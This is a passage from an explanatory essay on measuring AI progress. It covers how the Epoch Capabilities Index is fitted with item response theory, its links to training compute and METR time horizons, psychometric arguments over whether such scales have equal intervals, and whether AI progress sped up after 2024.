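| B | 140 | 98.9% | 38% |
| C | 150 | 99.8% | 62% |

The 10 points between B and C make a difference of about 24 percentage points on the new exam and less than one on the old. Running the formula backwards turns a score *s* into an ability:

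*C* = *D* + ln(*s*/(1 − *s*))/α

If each score could be off by one percentage point, B's ability is between 139.6 and 140.4 based on the new exam, but between 136 and 156 based on the old one. C's score on the old exam is consistent with any ability of 139 or higher.

If A had never taken the new exam and C had never taken the old one, the index could still compare them through B, which took both. B is 20 points above A on the old exam and C is 10 points above B on the new one, so C is 30 points above A. But B's score on the old exam is nearly perfect, so the same error of one percentage point means that C could be anywhere from 26 to 46 points above A. A chain of benchmarks can rank old and new models correctly and still leave the distance between them very uncertain. Estimating that distance more precisely requires linking models that score in the middle of the range on both tests.

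The example also assumed that the difficulties and slopes were known, but a real fit has to estimate them together with the abilities. Three abilities, two difficulties and two slopes make seven unknowns, or five once the zero point and unit are fixed. The six scores in the full table are barely enough to estimate these. With two scores missing, infinitely many combinations of values would fit the remaining four perfectly.

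Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to estimate 253 unknowns. That is a better ratio, but the scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores and used regularization, which penalizes large parameter values and so helps to choose between fits that match the scores about equally well.

As with Elo, the zero point is a convention. So is the unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units is worth about 24 ECI points. Zero doesn't mean an absence of ability on either scale, so GPT-5's 15% higher score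 doesn't make it 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, although Lewis objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals.

### What the index shows about compute

Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*F* is the training compute, *k* is the return to compute, and *b* rises as algorithms and data improve. Because developers tend to adopt better algorithms and more compute at the same time, their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated *k* within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation included four models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168.

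Each doubling of compute then adds 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points), whatever the starting level. The gain from one more unit of compute is *k*/*F*, where *k* is 0.168 and *F* is compute, so it halves whenever compute doubles.

Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a straight line, and the slope varied from 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1 to 0.20 for LLaMA 2. These differences greatly change compute estimates for large gaps in ability. For example, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. Closing that gap through compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute at the average slope, 190 times at the highest and 6,300 times at the lowest.

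The straight line for ability implies a power law for individual benchmarks. Substituting that line into the logistic formula makes the odds of success proportional to *F*^(α*k*), so near the top of a benchmark the error rate falls as *F*^(−α*k*). On WinoGrande, where α is 1, the exponent is 0.168, which is close to the exponent of 0.155 for loss in the Chinchilla fit, perhaps by chance. The error rate falls faster on benchmarks with a larger α.

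The index can also be used to estimate algorithmic progress. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.30 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of about e^(0.297/0.168), or six, each year. The plausible range is wide, from no improvement to a factor of 50, because *k* is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a factor of 4 and the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives 20. Estimating *k* from all models at once gives about 3, but this method probably attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. A discovery that raised *k* would give a larger gain to developers with more compute.

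A sixfold improvement is about twice the 2.8-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. If the sixfold figure is right, frontier developers' effective compute has been growing about 30-fold a year instead of 14-fold. The exponent that links METR's most recent time horizons to effective compute would then fall from 0.87 to 0.68, and returns to effective compute would be diminishing faster than the earlier estimate suggested.

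There is a more direct route from compute to time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their ability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an *R*² of 0.85:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Combined with the formula for compute, this makes the horizon proportional to *F*^(3.69 × 0.168), or *F*^0.62. With algorithms held fixed, doubling the horizon would take about three times the compute. Each added unit of compute still adds less to the horizon than the last, but returns diminish much more slowly for horizons than for ability.

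Ho and colleagues also extrapolated the frontier's growth of about 0.55 units a year to forecast a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. They converted that score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives 17 weeks only if each week has 168 hours, so the forecast is more than a year of working time. Progress has kept up so far. The same trend implies a score of about 3.3 by autumn 2026, or a horizon of 33 hours, and METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, although it comes from a newer set of tasks. The forecast assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at their past rates, and Ho and colleagues warn that slower growth in compute or research sped up by AI could change it.

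### Whether the scale can saturate

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof". This is true in the sense that the formula sets no top score and the series can continue after old benchmarks saturate, as long as harder ones replace them. But the index can still lose its ability to measure the best models.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use a standard formula for how much one answer reveals about ability, known as its Fisher information:

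*I* = α²*p*(1 − *p*)

The information from separate answers adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate of ability can't be smaller than one divided by the total. A question gives the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. At a 99% chance, the information is about 25 times lower, so a tester would need 25 times as many questions for the same precision. At 99.9%, it is 250 times lower. Information also falls this way when a model fails nearly every question.

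*A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this uncertainty in ECI points. A model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, would have an estimated ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A model that scores 95% would have an estimated ECI of 176, plus or minus 4. The second margin is probably too wide, because the calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, and real scores vary less near the top. With the noise pattern in Epoch's current method, it would be about 1.7, still more than twice the margin at 50%.

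A model with a perfect score on every test has no finite ability estimate, just as a player with a perfect record has no finite Elo rating. Any number reported for such a model comes from the penalty or other assumptions in the fit. Epoch AI's current version of the index limits this problem by counting a perfect score as 99.9%. It also includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on everything would therefore have no ECI until someone built harder tests.

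Harder tests don't help immediately, either, because when nearly every model fails a new benchmark, its difficulty can be estimated only poorly. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. As better models produce more informative scores, the difficulty estimates change, and the ECIs of older models can shift even if nobody retests them.

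Faulty questions lower the ceiling on measured ability. If 7% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong and the fit assumes that 100% is possible, a perfect model would score 93%, or about 13-to-1 odds of success. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15, that would place it just 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whatever its true ability.

Anthropic ran into the shortage of hard tests in 2026, when it used its own version of the index to assess Claude Mythos Preview. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars on the model's score were "quite large". According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of the results, most of the benchmarks were below the model's level. Adding hundreds of easy tests hardly improves the estimate for the best model.

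### How much depends on the choice of benchmarks

Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths. Long-run trends seem less sensitive to the selection. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the index 100 times, the median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. However, this test can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share, such as the collection's lean towards mathematics and reasoning, because random subsets have it too.

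The weights also depend partly on how questions happen to be grouped into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would roughly double its influence, even though no model had answered a new question. Fitting individual questions would solve this, but the index would have to leave out many benchmarks for which only the average score is available.

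Developers might also inflate the index by training for the benchmarks they report. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with benchmarks that no major developer had reported. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also miss any inflation if developers had trained equally hard for both groups.

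Sparse data are a bigger problem for the early years. An extended fit put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, although many users had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed the later step less because OpenAI released several models in between, but they also consider the early estimates especially unreliable.

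The data do not determine the link function, which is the assumed curve from ability to score. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of the logistic curve, and it predicted scores about equally well. The choice matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, where a small gain in accuracy implies a large gain in ability under the logistic curve but not under the straight line.

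### One ability or several

The case for a single score is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a statistical method to look for shared patterns and found that one general pattern accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second pattern, much weaker and only borderline significant, combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude.

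The same analysis offers two explanations for the general pattern. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because their customers want all of them. The correlations are consistent with both, since even unrelated skills would be correlated across models if developers improved them all every year. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for separate abilities, because it suggests that Anthropic's work on coding did not bring equal gains in mathematics.

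Models with the same ECI can differ a lot on a particular test. In Epoch AI's data, Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an ECI of about 104, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Falcon scored 25% and Qwen scored 66%. Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are more useful to someone who needs a model for one of those fields.

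A single ability scale fits comparisons between people and AI models even less well. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. On a single scale, if people beat a model on one benchmark, they must have more ability and so should beat it on all the others.

A 2026 extension of the index therefore has four axes and scores groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. By late summer the best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, though this may reflect broad recall more than skill at doing science. They were reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and were probably better than the average person but worse than experts on abstract puzzles. The fourth axis covers older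 question-answering tests, which nobody has given to the latest models. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

Still, the four axes depend partly on the assumptions used to fit them. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different axes. The final version assumes that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average person on abstract puzzles.

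Multidimensional models have this difficulty in general. They usually replace the single ability with a weighted sum:

P(correct) = σ(α(θ₁*K*₁ + θ₂*K*₂ + … − δ))

Each θ is one of the model's abilities, and each *K* is the weight a question gives it. Suppose the two abilities are algebra and geometry. An analyst could replace them with "algebra plus geometry" and "algebra minus geometry", adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions. The analyst couldn't tell from the scores alone which pair is real. *SkillEval (2026)* criticises multidimensional IRT on these grounds and proposes a method for finding skills people can recognise. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning (2026)* keeps a general ability and adds a separate one for each domain.

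Predicting new results is a better test of how many axes are worth including, because nobody has to name them. Krumdick and colleagues gave 109,564 questions from 163 tasks to 65 models. They fitted a general ability and three others to 55 of the models, then asked each of the remaining 10 a few questions from some of the tasks. The questions were chosen one at a time to be as informative as possible. The fit then predicted a model's accuracy on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points after 16 questions and less than 6 after 128.

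In some conditions, a model with a single axis predicted nearly as well as one with several. When Krumdick and colleagues chose all the questions in advance, the single-axis model matched the larger one until the sample reached about 32 questions. The extra axes helped more when the questions came from many different tasks. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore seems to come from general ability, with useful corrections from the other axes.

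The tasks were new only to the 10 models under test. The other 55 had already answered every question, so the fit could estimate from their answers how hard the tasks were and which abilities they required. The main analysis also left out reasoning models. A high score is a good guide to work that no benchmark covers only if there is a deep general ability. If developers have instead been improving many separate skills, a model could have a very high ECI and still be poor at a job nobody has trained it for.

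## The view that no scale shows the size of an advance

The ECI has risen in a fairly straight line while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially, although the two scales rate many of the same models. Lewis argues that neither chart shows how fast AI is really improving. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap comes from assumptions researchers make when they build the scale. Psychologists have had the same argument about exam and intelligence scores for decades. Lewis's argument seriously weakens claims that progress is "exponential" or "hitting the wall", but it doesn't affect a few useful comparisons, such as how many months one model is behind another.

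### Why claims about speed need equal steps

A claim that progress has sped up needs an interval scale, on which a gain of one point means the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Lewis thinks benchmark scores fail this requirement because a score reflects performance on a test, which in turn reflects the wider ability people care about. Even if these two connections are loose, scores can still rank people, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But nobody would conclude that the first person is 50% better. That conclusion would require both connections to be almost as regular as a law of physics.

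The value of a given gain in success rate may also differ from one use to another. An autopilot that fails on one flight in a hundred is useless, so nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percentage point. In scientific research, going from no chance of a breakthrough to a 1% chance could be transformative, and might matter more than going from 1% to 50%.

Item response theory seems to offer equal steps, since it converts scores into units of ability. However, those units depend on the assumed link function. Take the ECI formula,

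score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

and replace the model's capability *C* with *A* = e^*C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D* with *B* = e^*D*. The formula becomes

score = *A*^α / (*A*^α + *B*^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores. Steady growth in *C* is exponential growth in *A*, and no benchmark result could show which is the real ability.

Researchers could also keep the units and change the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues' logistic curve had an *R*² of 0.864 and their clipped straight line had one of 0.868, so the data provide little basis for choosing between them. Lewis considers this a minor problem for long-run trends. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives similar results, because ECI and rank have a correlation of about 0.97.

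Lewis is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 12% to 27% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark consists of chess puzzles, science questions or programming tasks. There is no obvious reason for this to be true. If benchmarks can have different curves, a real slowdown could look like steady progress because newer benchmarks happen to spread the best models further apart. He suspects that a related distortion produced some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

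Ranks avoid these assumptions, but they can't measure the speed of progress. A developer raises the top rank by one if it releases a large upgrade all at once, and by a hundred if it releases the same upgrade in a hundred small steps.

### One finding on two axes

METR gives every model it tests the same tasks, so the number of tasks a model completes almost determines its fitted ability. In METR's formula, that ability is the logarithm of the model's time horizon. Lewis found that the horizon roughly doubled with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks completed. A steady rise in the share of tasks completed is therefore nearly the same result as an exponential rise in the horizon.

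In Ho and colleagues' conversion formula, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 of their units, or about 4.5 ECI points. A reader who commented on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concluded that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, and that linear progress on one is exponential improvement. The reader is right about the arithmetic but doesn't answer Lewis's question of whether either unit measures capability in equal steps.

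He illustrates the difference with two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719 minutes. The table shows this step alongside earlier ones. It uses METR's published horizons, some of which come from an older version of the test.

| Step | Minutes gained | Share of all minutes gained | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
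| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 4 | 1% | 6.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 133 | 18% | 5.1 | 35% |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 156 | 22% | 1.1 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 59% | 1.3 | 9% |

If capability is proportional to minutes of task horizon, an update that took about ten weeks was a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, including the invention of language models and of reasoning models. Measured in doublings, the update added 1.3 to the roughly 13 since GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. By the conversions above, it was worth about 8 percentage points on METR's tasks, or 6 points on the ECI.

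Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon is very uncertain. Lewis calculates that at 80% success, the step was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the problem would remain without this unusual model, because any quantity that doubles gains as much in its last doubling as in its entire earlier history. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the latest four months would always add more than all the time before them. Changing the unit or zero point would not help, because the relative sizes of the steps would stay the same.

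This is good evidence that people don't mean minutes when they talk about capability, but it doesn't show that they mean doublings. Someone who wants to hand over longer jobs may care about those 426 extra minutes.

Lewis still thinks some scales are better than others. People can often judge which of two gaps is larger, even without a unit. For example, the United States and North Korea are further apart in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States. In the same way, Lewis accepts that the ECI is closer to an equal-step scale than the ECI raised to the power of 250 would be. These judgements become unreliable for finer comparisons. It is hard to say whether China and Turkey are further apart than Turkey and Norway, and most disputes about the speed of AI progress are closer to this harder kind of comparison.

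### Why harder tasks might take people exponentially longer

An exponential trend found by several methods and in several fields seems to need an explanation. Lewis suggests that it comes from the people who set the task lengths. In his account, the time *t* that a person needs is

*t* = *k* × 10^(*d* − *a*)

where *d* is the task's difficulty, *a* is the person's ability and *k* is a constant. A task one unit harder takes the same person ten times as long. Taking logarithms gives

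log₁₀ *t* = *d* − *a* + log₁₀ *k*

At a model's 50% horizon, task difficulty equals the model's ability. If the people timed on the tasks stay the same, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the model's ability. Steady improvement in ability would therefore make the horizon grow exponentially, simply because somewhat harder tasks take people many times longer.

This agrees with everyday experience. An adult recalls the answer to 7 × 8 far faster than a child who has to work it out. The same adult might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer in an hour, but few people would say that the student is hundreds of times better at maths. Psychologists have found that completion times are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and they often model ability as a factor that multiplies or divides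 the time. Consistent with this, METR's staff fixed problems in its code several times faster than contractors did. On this view a task has no single length, because a task that takes one group two hours may take another group one hour or four.

The suggestion makes the exponential less mysterious, but it can't establish that ability is really the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis concedes that the distortion might lie in our intuition. Eyes and ears respond roughly to the logarithm of brightness and loudness, and people's sense of ability might compress real differences in the same way. The evidence from completion times can't settle the matter either, because it assumes a scale of difficulty whose steps are open to the same doubt. Even the logarithm of human time is an uneven scale for AI models, since the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks covers nearly four doublings.

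### The same dispute over mental tests

Stevens wrote that a scale is not even an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes all its values. Squaring every ECI score would leave the ranking of models unchanged, so a list of the best models needs only an ordinal scale. But the squared scores might not support a claim that progress has sped up, even if the original scores did. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

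In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, the psychologist Joel Michell (1997) divided measurement into two tasks. Scientists have to show that an attribute is quantitative, and they have to find a way to estimate its amounts. He thought psychologists had skipped the first, harder task, helped by Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numbers according to a rule, which almost any scoring procedure meets.

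An attribute is quantitative only if its levels can be added as well as ordered. A length of three metres, for example, is made up of a length of two metres and a length of one metre. Nobody could explain what would make one test question require exactly twice as much ability as another. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, called the field pathological because psychometricians assumed that the attributes they studied were quantitative and had largely stopped noticing the assumption.

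Defenders of item response theory replied that their models can fail to fit the data, so a good fit supports the models' assumptions, including the assumption that ability is a quantity. Michell answered that test designers usually throw out questions that fit badly, and can get a good fit to almost any model if they throw out enough of them. The defence has a further problem with the ECI, whose logistic and clipped-line versions fit equally well but assign different intervals, so a good fit cannot be evidence for either set.

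Michell also pointed out a paradox in item response theory. Its intervals come from the randomness in people's answers, so better experimental control would make them disappear. If testers removed every source of chance error, each person would pass all questions up to a certain difficulty and fail all harder ones. The results would then show only the order of people and questions. A person who passed ten questions would be ahead of one who passed nine, but there would be no way to tell by how much.

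Lewis answers that a smooth curve can carry more information than a sharp pass mark, provided that the chance of success really depends on ability. Evidence from AI fits this reply poorly, because a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail. Much of the smoothness of METR's curve must therefore come from differences between tasks rather than from chance in the model's performance.

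There is a way to test for quantity using only order. Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, showed that the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope, is a special case of a general theory of measurement. In that theory, two attributes are quantitative if their effects on an outcome combine by addition, which imposes conditions on the order of the outcomes. For AI models, one of them would work as follows:

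- Model A does at least as well on test Y as model B does on test X.
- Model B does at least as well on test Z as model C does on test Y.
- Model A must then do at least as well on test Z as model C does on test X.

If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, adding the first two statements cancels B's ability and Y's difficulty and leaves the third. A violation that chance could not explain would show that ability and difficulty don't combine additively. The original theory made no allowance for chance, which made it hard to apply to real data. The Rasch model avoids this problem by using probabilities, and Perline and colleagues used it to predict how people would fare on parole.

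This support doesn't extend to the ECI, because its benchmarks have different slopes. On Epoch AI's fitted curves, WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for weaker models and harder for stronger ones. Someone could perhaps assemble benchmarks with equal slopes and fit a Rasch model to them. Lewis accepts that this would produce equal intervals, but they would measure the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and wider capability could be almost any increasing function of those log-odds.

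At the other extreme, Robert Mokken's models from the 1970s require only that the chance of success on each question rises with ability and that the curves for different questions don't cross. These assumptions are easier to believe, but they give only a ranking. A researcher can therefore have equal intervals on a narrow measure of test performance or a believable ranking on a broad one, and the ECI is somewhere in between.

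The psychometrician Susan Embretson accepted that mental abilities have "no natural metric" but defended the Rasch model because equal intervals on it have the same meaning for the log-odds of success. Michell replied that usefulness isn't evidence that an attribute is quantitative. For AI, Embretson's defence seems reasonable as long as the conclusion is about test performance. It doesn't support a statement such as "AI is becoming intelligent exponentially".

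### A gap that grows or shrinks with the scale

The choice of scale has changed the results of research on schools. Suppose one pupil scores 20 and another 30 when they start school, and 60 and 75 three years later. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15. On a natural logarithmic scale, which keeps all four scores in the same order, it has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.22.

In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, Bond and Lang (2013) tested how much the choice of scale matters. They transformed reading scores from two large American surveys in different ways that kept the pupils in the same order. In one survey, plausible transformations reversed the growth of the gap between Black and white pupils, and in the other they greatly reduced it. They concluded that all the growth up to the end of first grade, and some of the later growth, probably came from choices about the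 scale. Chang (2021) explains that the smallest and largest gaps such transformations allow are too far apart to be informative.

Whether cheap AI models are catching up with expensive ones also depends on the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers whose losses move closer together when measured by their difference but further apart when measured by their ratio, as happens with the two pupils' scores on the two scales.

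In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang later gave the intervals a meaning by replacing each test score with the average schooling that pupils with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large but roughly constant. A year of schooling is a real unit, so people can interpret the size of this gap. However, the result concerns reading skill only as a predictor of education, and a scale based on later earnings could give a different answer. Lewis regards money as the least bad unit of this kind for AI.

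### Can a scale earn its intervals?

Games are the best case for a scale with meaningful ratios, because doubling a player's Bradley-Terry strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a strength of zero means always losing. For a chess program built to win games, being good at chess is nearly the same as being likely to win. Lewis accepts this, but doubts that it applies to most work, where the aim is to solve a problem rather than beat an opponent.

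He gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1% will nearly always hire the better one, who will then have a much higher "job Elo". An employer who notices only differences of 50% or more will hire the two about equally often, so their ratings will be close. The gap in ratings differs between the two cases even though the applicants' abilities are the same.

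The history of temperature offers more hope. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers also gave different intervals, because the two liquids don't expand at exactly the same rate as they warm. Scientists improved the instruments and the theory together until they had a scale that nearly everyone trusted. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in repeating this, since a model doesn't get tired, they can reset it and test it again, and they have a fairly regular law relating loss to compute. But early thermometers gave roughly similar readings and had fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, while AI scales differ in the basic shape of the progress they show.

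Prediction is a good test of whether a scale is useful. For example, Krumdick and colleagues' ability scores predicted a model's accuracy on tasks it had not attempted. But capability *C* and its exponential *A* give identical predictions, so scientists would need another reason to prefer one, such as a theory that is much simpler on that scale. Scientists have some choice even with temperature. One reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that someone could reasonably treat the step from 10 to 100 kelvins as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000.

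### Comparisons that survive rescaling

Researchers can avoid the problem by asking questions whose answers don't depend on the intervals between scores. In education, Ho and Haertel developed "metric-free" comparisons, which stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores. They used them to compare achievement gaps across four testing programmes in California. Penney (2017) proposed a method of normalising test scores that has the same property. Three comparisons of this kind are useful for AI.

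Scores can show which model is ahead even if they do not show by how much. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Squaring those scores would not change the order, but choosing different tests would. On Epoch's separate index for software engineering, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. The order can also depend on the required success rate. In METR's original estimates, reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon so far, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

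A model can also rank highest on a scale and still not be good enough for real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A lag in months is more informative than a rank. The lag is the time since a leading model first reached the score that a weaker model has today. Rescaling changes both scores in the same way, so the lag stays the same. On Ho and colleagues' trend, the frontier has risen by about 13 ECI points a year, so Sol's deficit of 4 points corresponds to roughly three or four months. This estimate is approximate because it uses an average pace instead of the date on which a model first scored 162.

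Estimates of how many months a model is ahead are less secure than estimates of how many months it is behind, because there is no record of future models to compare it with. Benjamin Todd estimated from Anthropic's version of the index that Claude Mythos made about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Such a figure depends on how the old trend would have continued, and therefore on the scale. For example, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was equal to between four and five months of progress if time horizons double every 3.6 months, but nearly ten if they grow by a fixed number of minutes a month, at the pace between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

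A lag also doesn't show how much the delay matters. Four months may be trivial when models are improving slowly, but decisive if the leading model has just become able to do something dangerous or very profitable. If the lag stays at four months while progress speeds up, the difference in what the two models can do could be growing.

The third comparison is the amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level. If an older and a newer model have the same score, and the newer one took a tenth of the compute to train, methods have become ten times as efficient at that level. This result holds on any scale that preserves the order of scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, but their estimate depends more on the scale than a direct comparison does, because it relies on their straight line between ability and the logarithm of compute.

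How efficiently methods reach an old level of capability doesn't determine what they can achieve at a higher one. As Lewis notes, a developer who can match last year's model with a tenth of the compute won't necessarily get a model ten times as capable by using the full amount. The compute needed to reach a series of levels also doesn't show by itself whether returns diminish. If three successive levels take 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, the second and third each take ten times as much as the one before, whichever scale is used to measure capability. But whether the second step was as large an advance as the first depends on the distances between the levels.

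## Whether AI progress sped up after 2024, or only its measures did

The ECI and the time horizon have both risen faster since 2024. If the units on each scale stayed the same size, AI began improving almost twice as fast. Lewis suspects the units changed, because new kinds of test came into use at about the same time as new kinds of model. The change of tests probably explains part of the faster rise, but not all of it, since OpenAI and Anthropic passed through the same range of scores and sped up at different times. The dispute affects safety policy because Anthropic has defined one of its thresholds by a doubling in the pace of progress.

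### Two trends that bend upwards

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by about 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also started almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

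A test for a change of pace compares a straight line with one that bends:

score = *a* + *b*·*t* + *d*·max(0, *t* − τ)

Here *t* is the date, *b* is the earlier pace, τ is the date of the bend and *d* is the change in pace. A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit counts as evidence of a bend only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the bend in April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares this increase with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

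In the September 2026 comparison, Epoch instead fitted separate lines to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models and 13 reasoning models. It repeated both fits on 500 bootstrap versions of the index to show how much random error in the scores could change the slopes. This can't show whether a point at 150 means the same as a point at 130, because every version uses the same basic scale.

The older pace also depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Without GPT-4, a straight line through the other nine non-reasoning models rises by about 11 points a year, much closer to the 14 for reasoning models. Epoch's earlier analysis depends less on GPT-4 because it goes back to December 2021, but Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

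Progress may have sped up before reasoning models arrived. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the faster growth in time horizons to February or March 2024 and finds several models without built-in reasoning on the faster trend. If that date is right, reasoning can't be the whole cause, but Epoch dates the same change more than half a year later.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's results from November 2026 still showed roughly tenfold growth.

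The time horizon and ECI scales agree closely. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. A doubling time of seven months is then equivalent to 7.7 points a year, and one of 3.6 months to 15, almost the same as Epoch's figures of 8 and 15. But Ho and colleagues obtained the conversion by fitting one scale to the other, so some of the agreement results from the fit. Both scales could also be distorted in the same way.

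### How new tests could bend a scale

Suppose models gain 14 points a year in reasoning and 2 points a year in everything else, and both rates stay constant. Tests that weight the two equally would show a gain of 8 points a year. If researchers then switched to tests of reasoning alone, the measured gain would rise to 14 points a year, even though models were not improving faster at anything.

Lewis thinks something similar happened to the ECI. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were training into reasoning models. If the index came to reflect these skills more heavily, the fit would give newer models higher ability scores and newer benchmarks steeper slopes, meaning that they discriminate more sharply between models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 do discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older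 ones, or about twice as sharply without regularization, which shrinks the fitted slopes.

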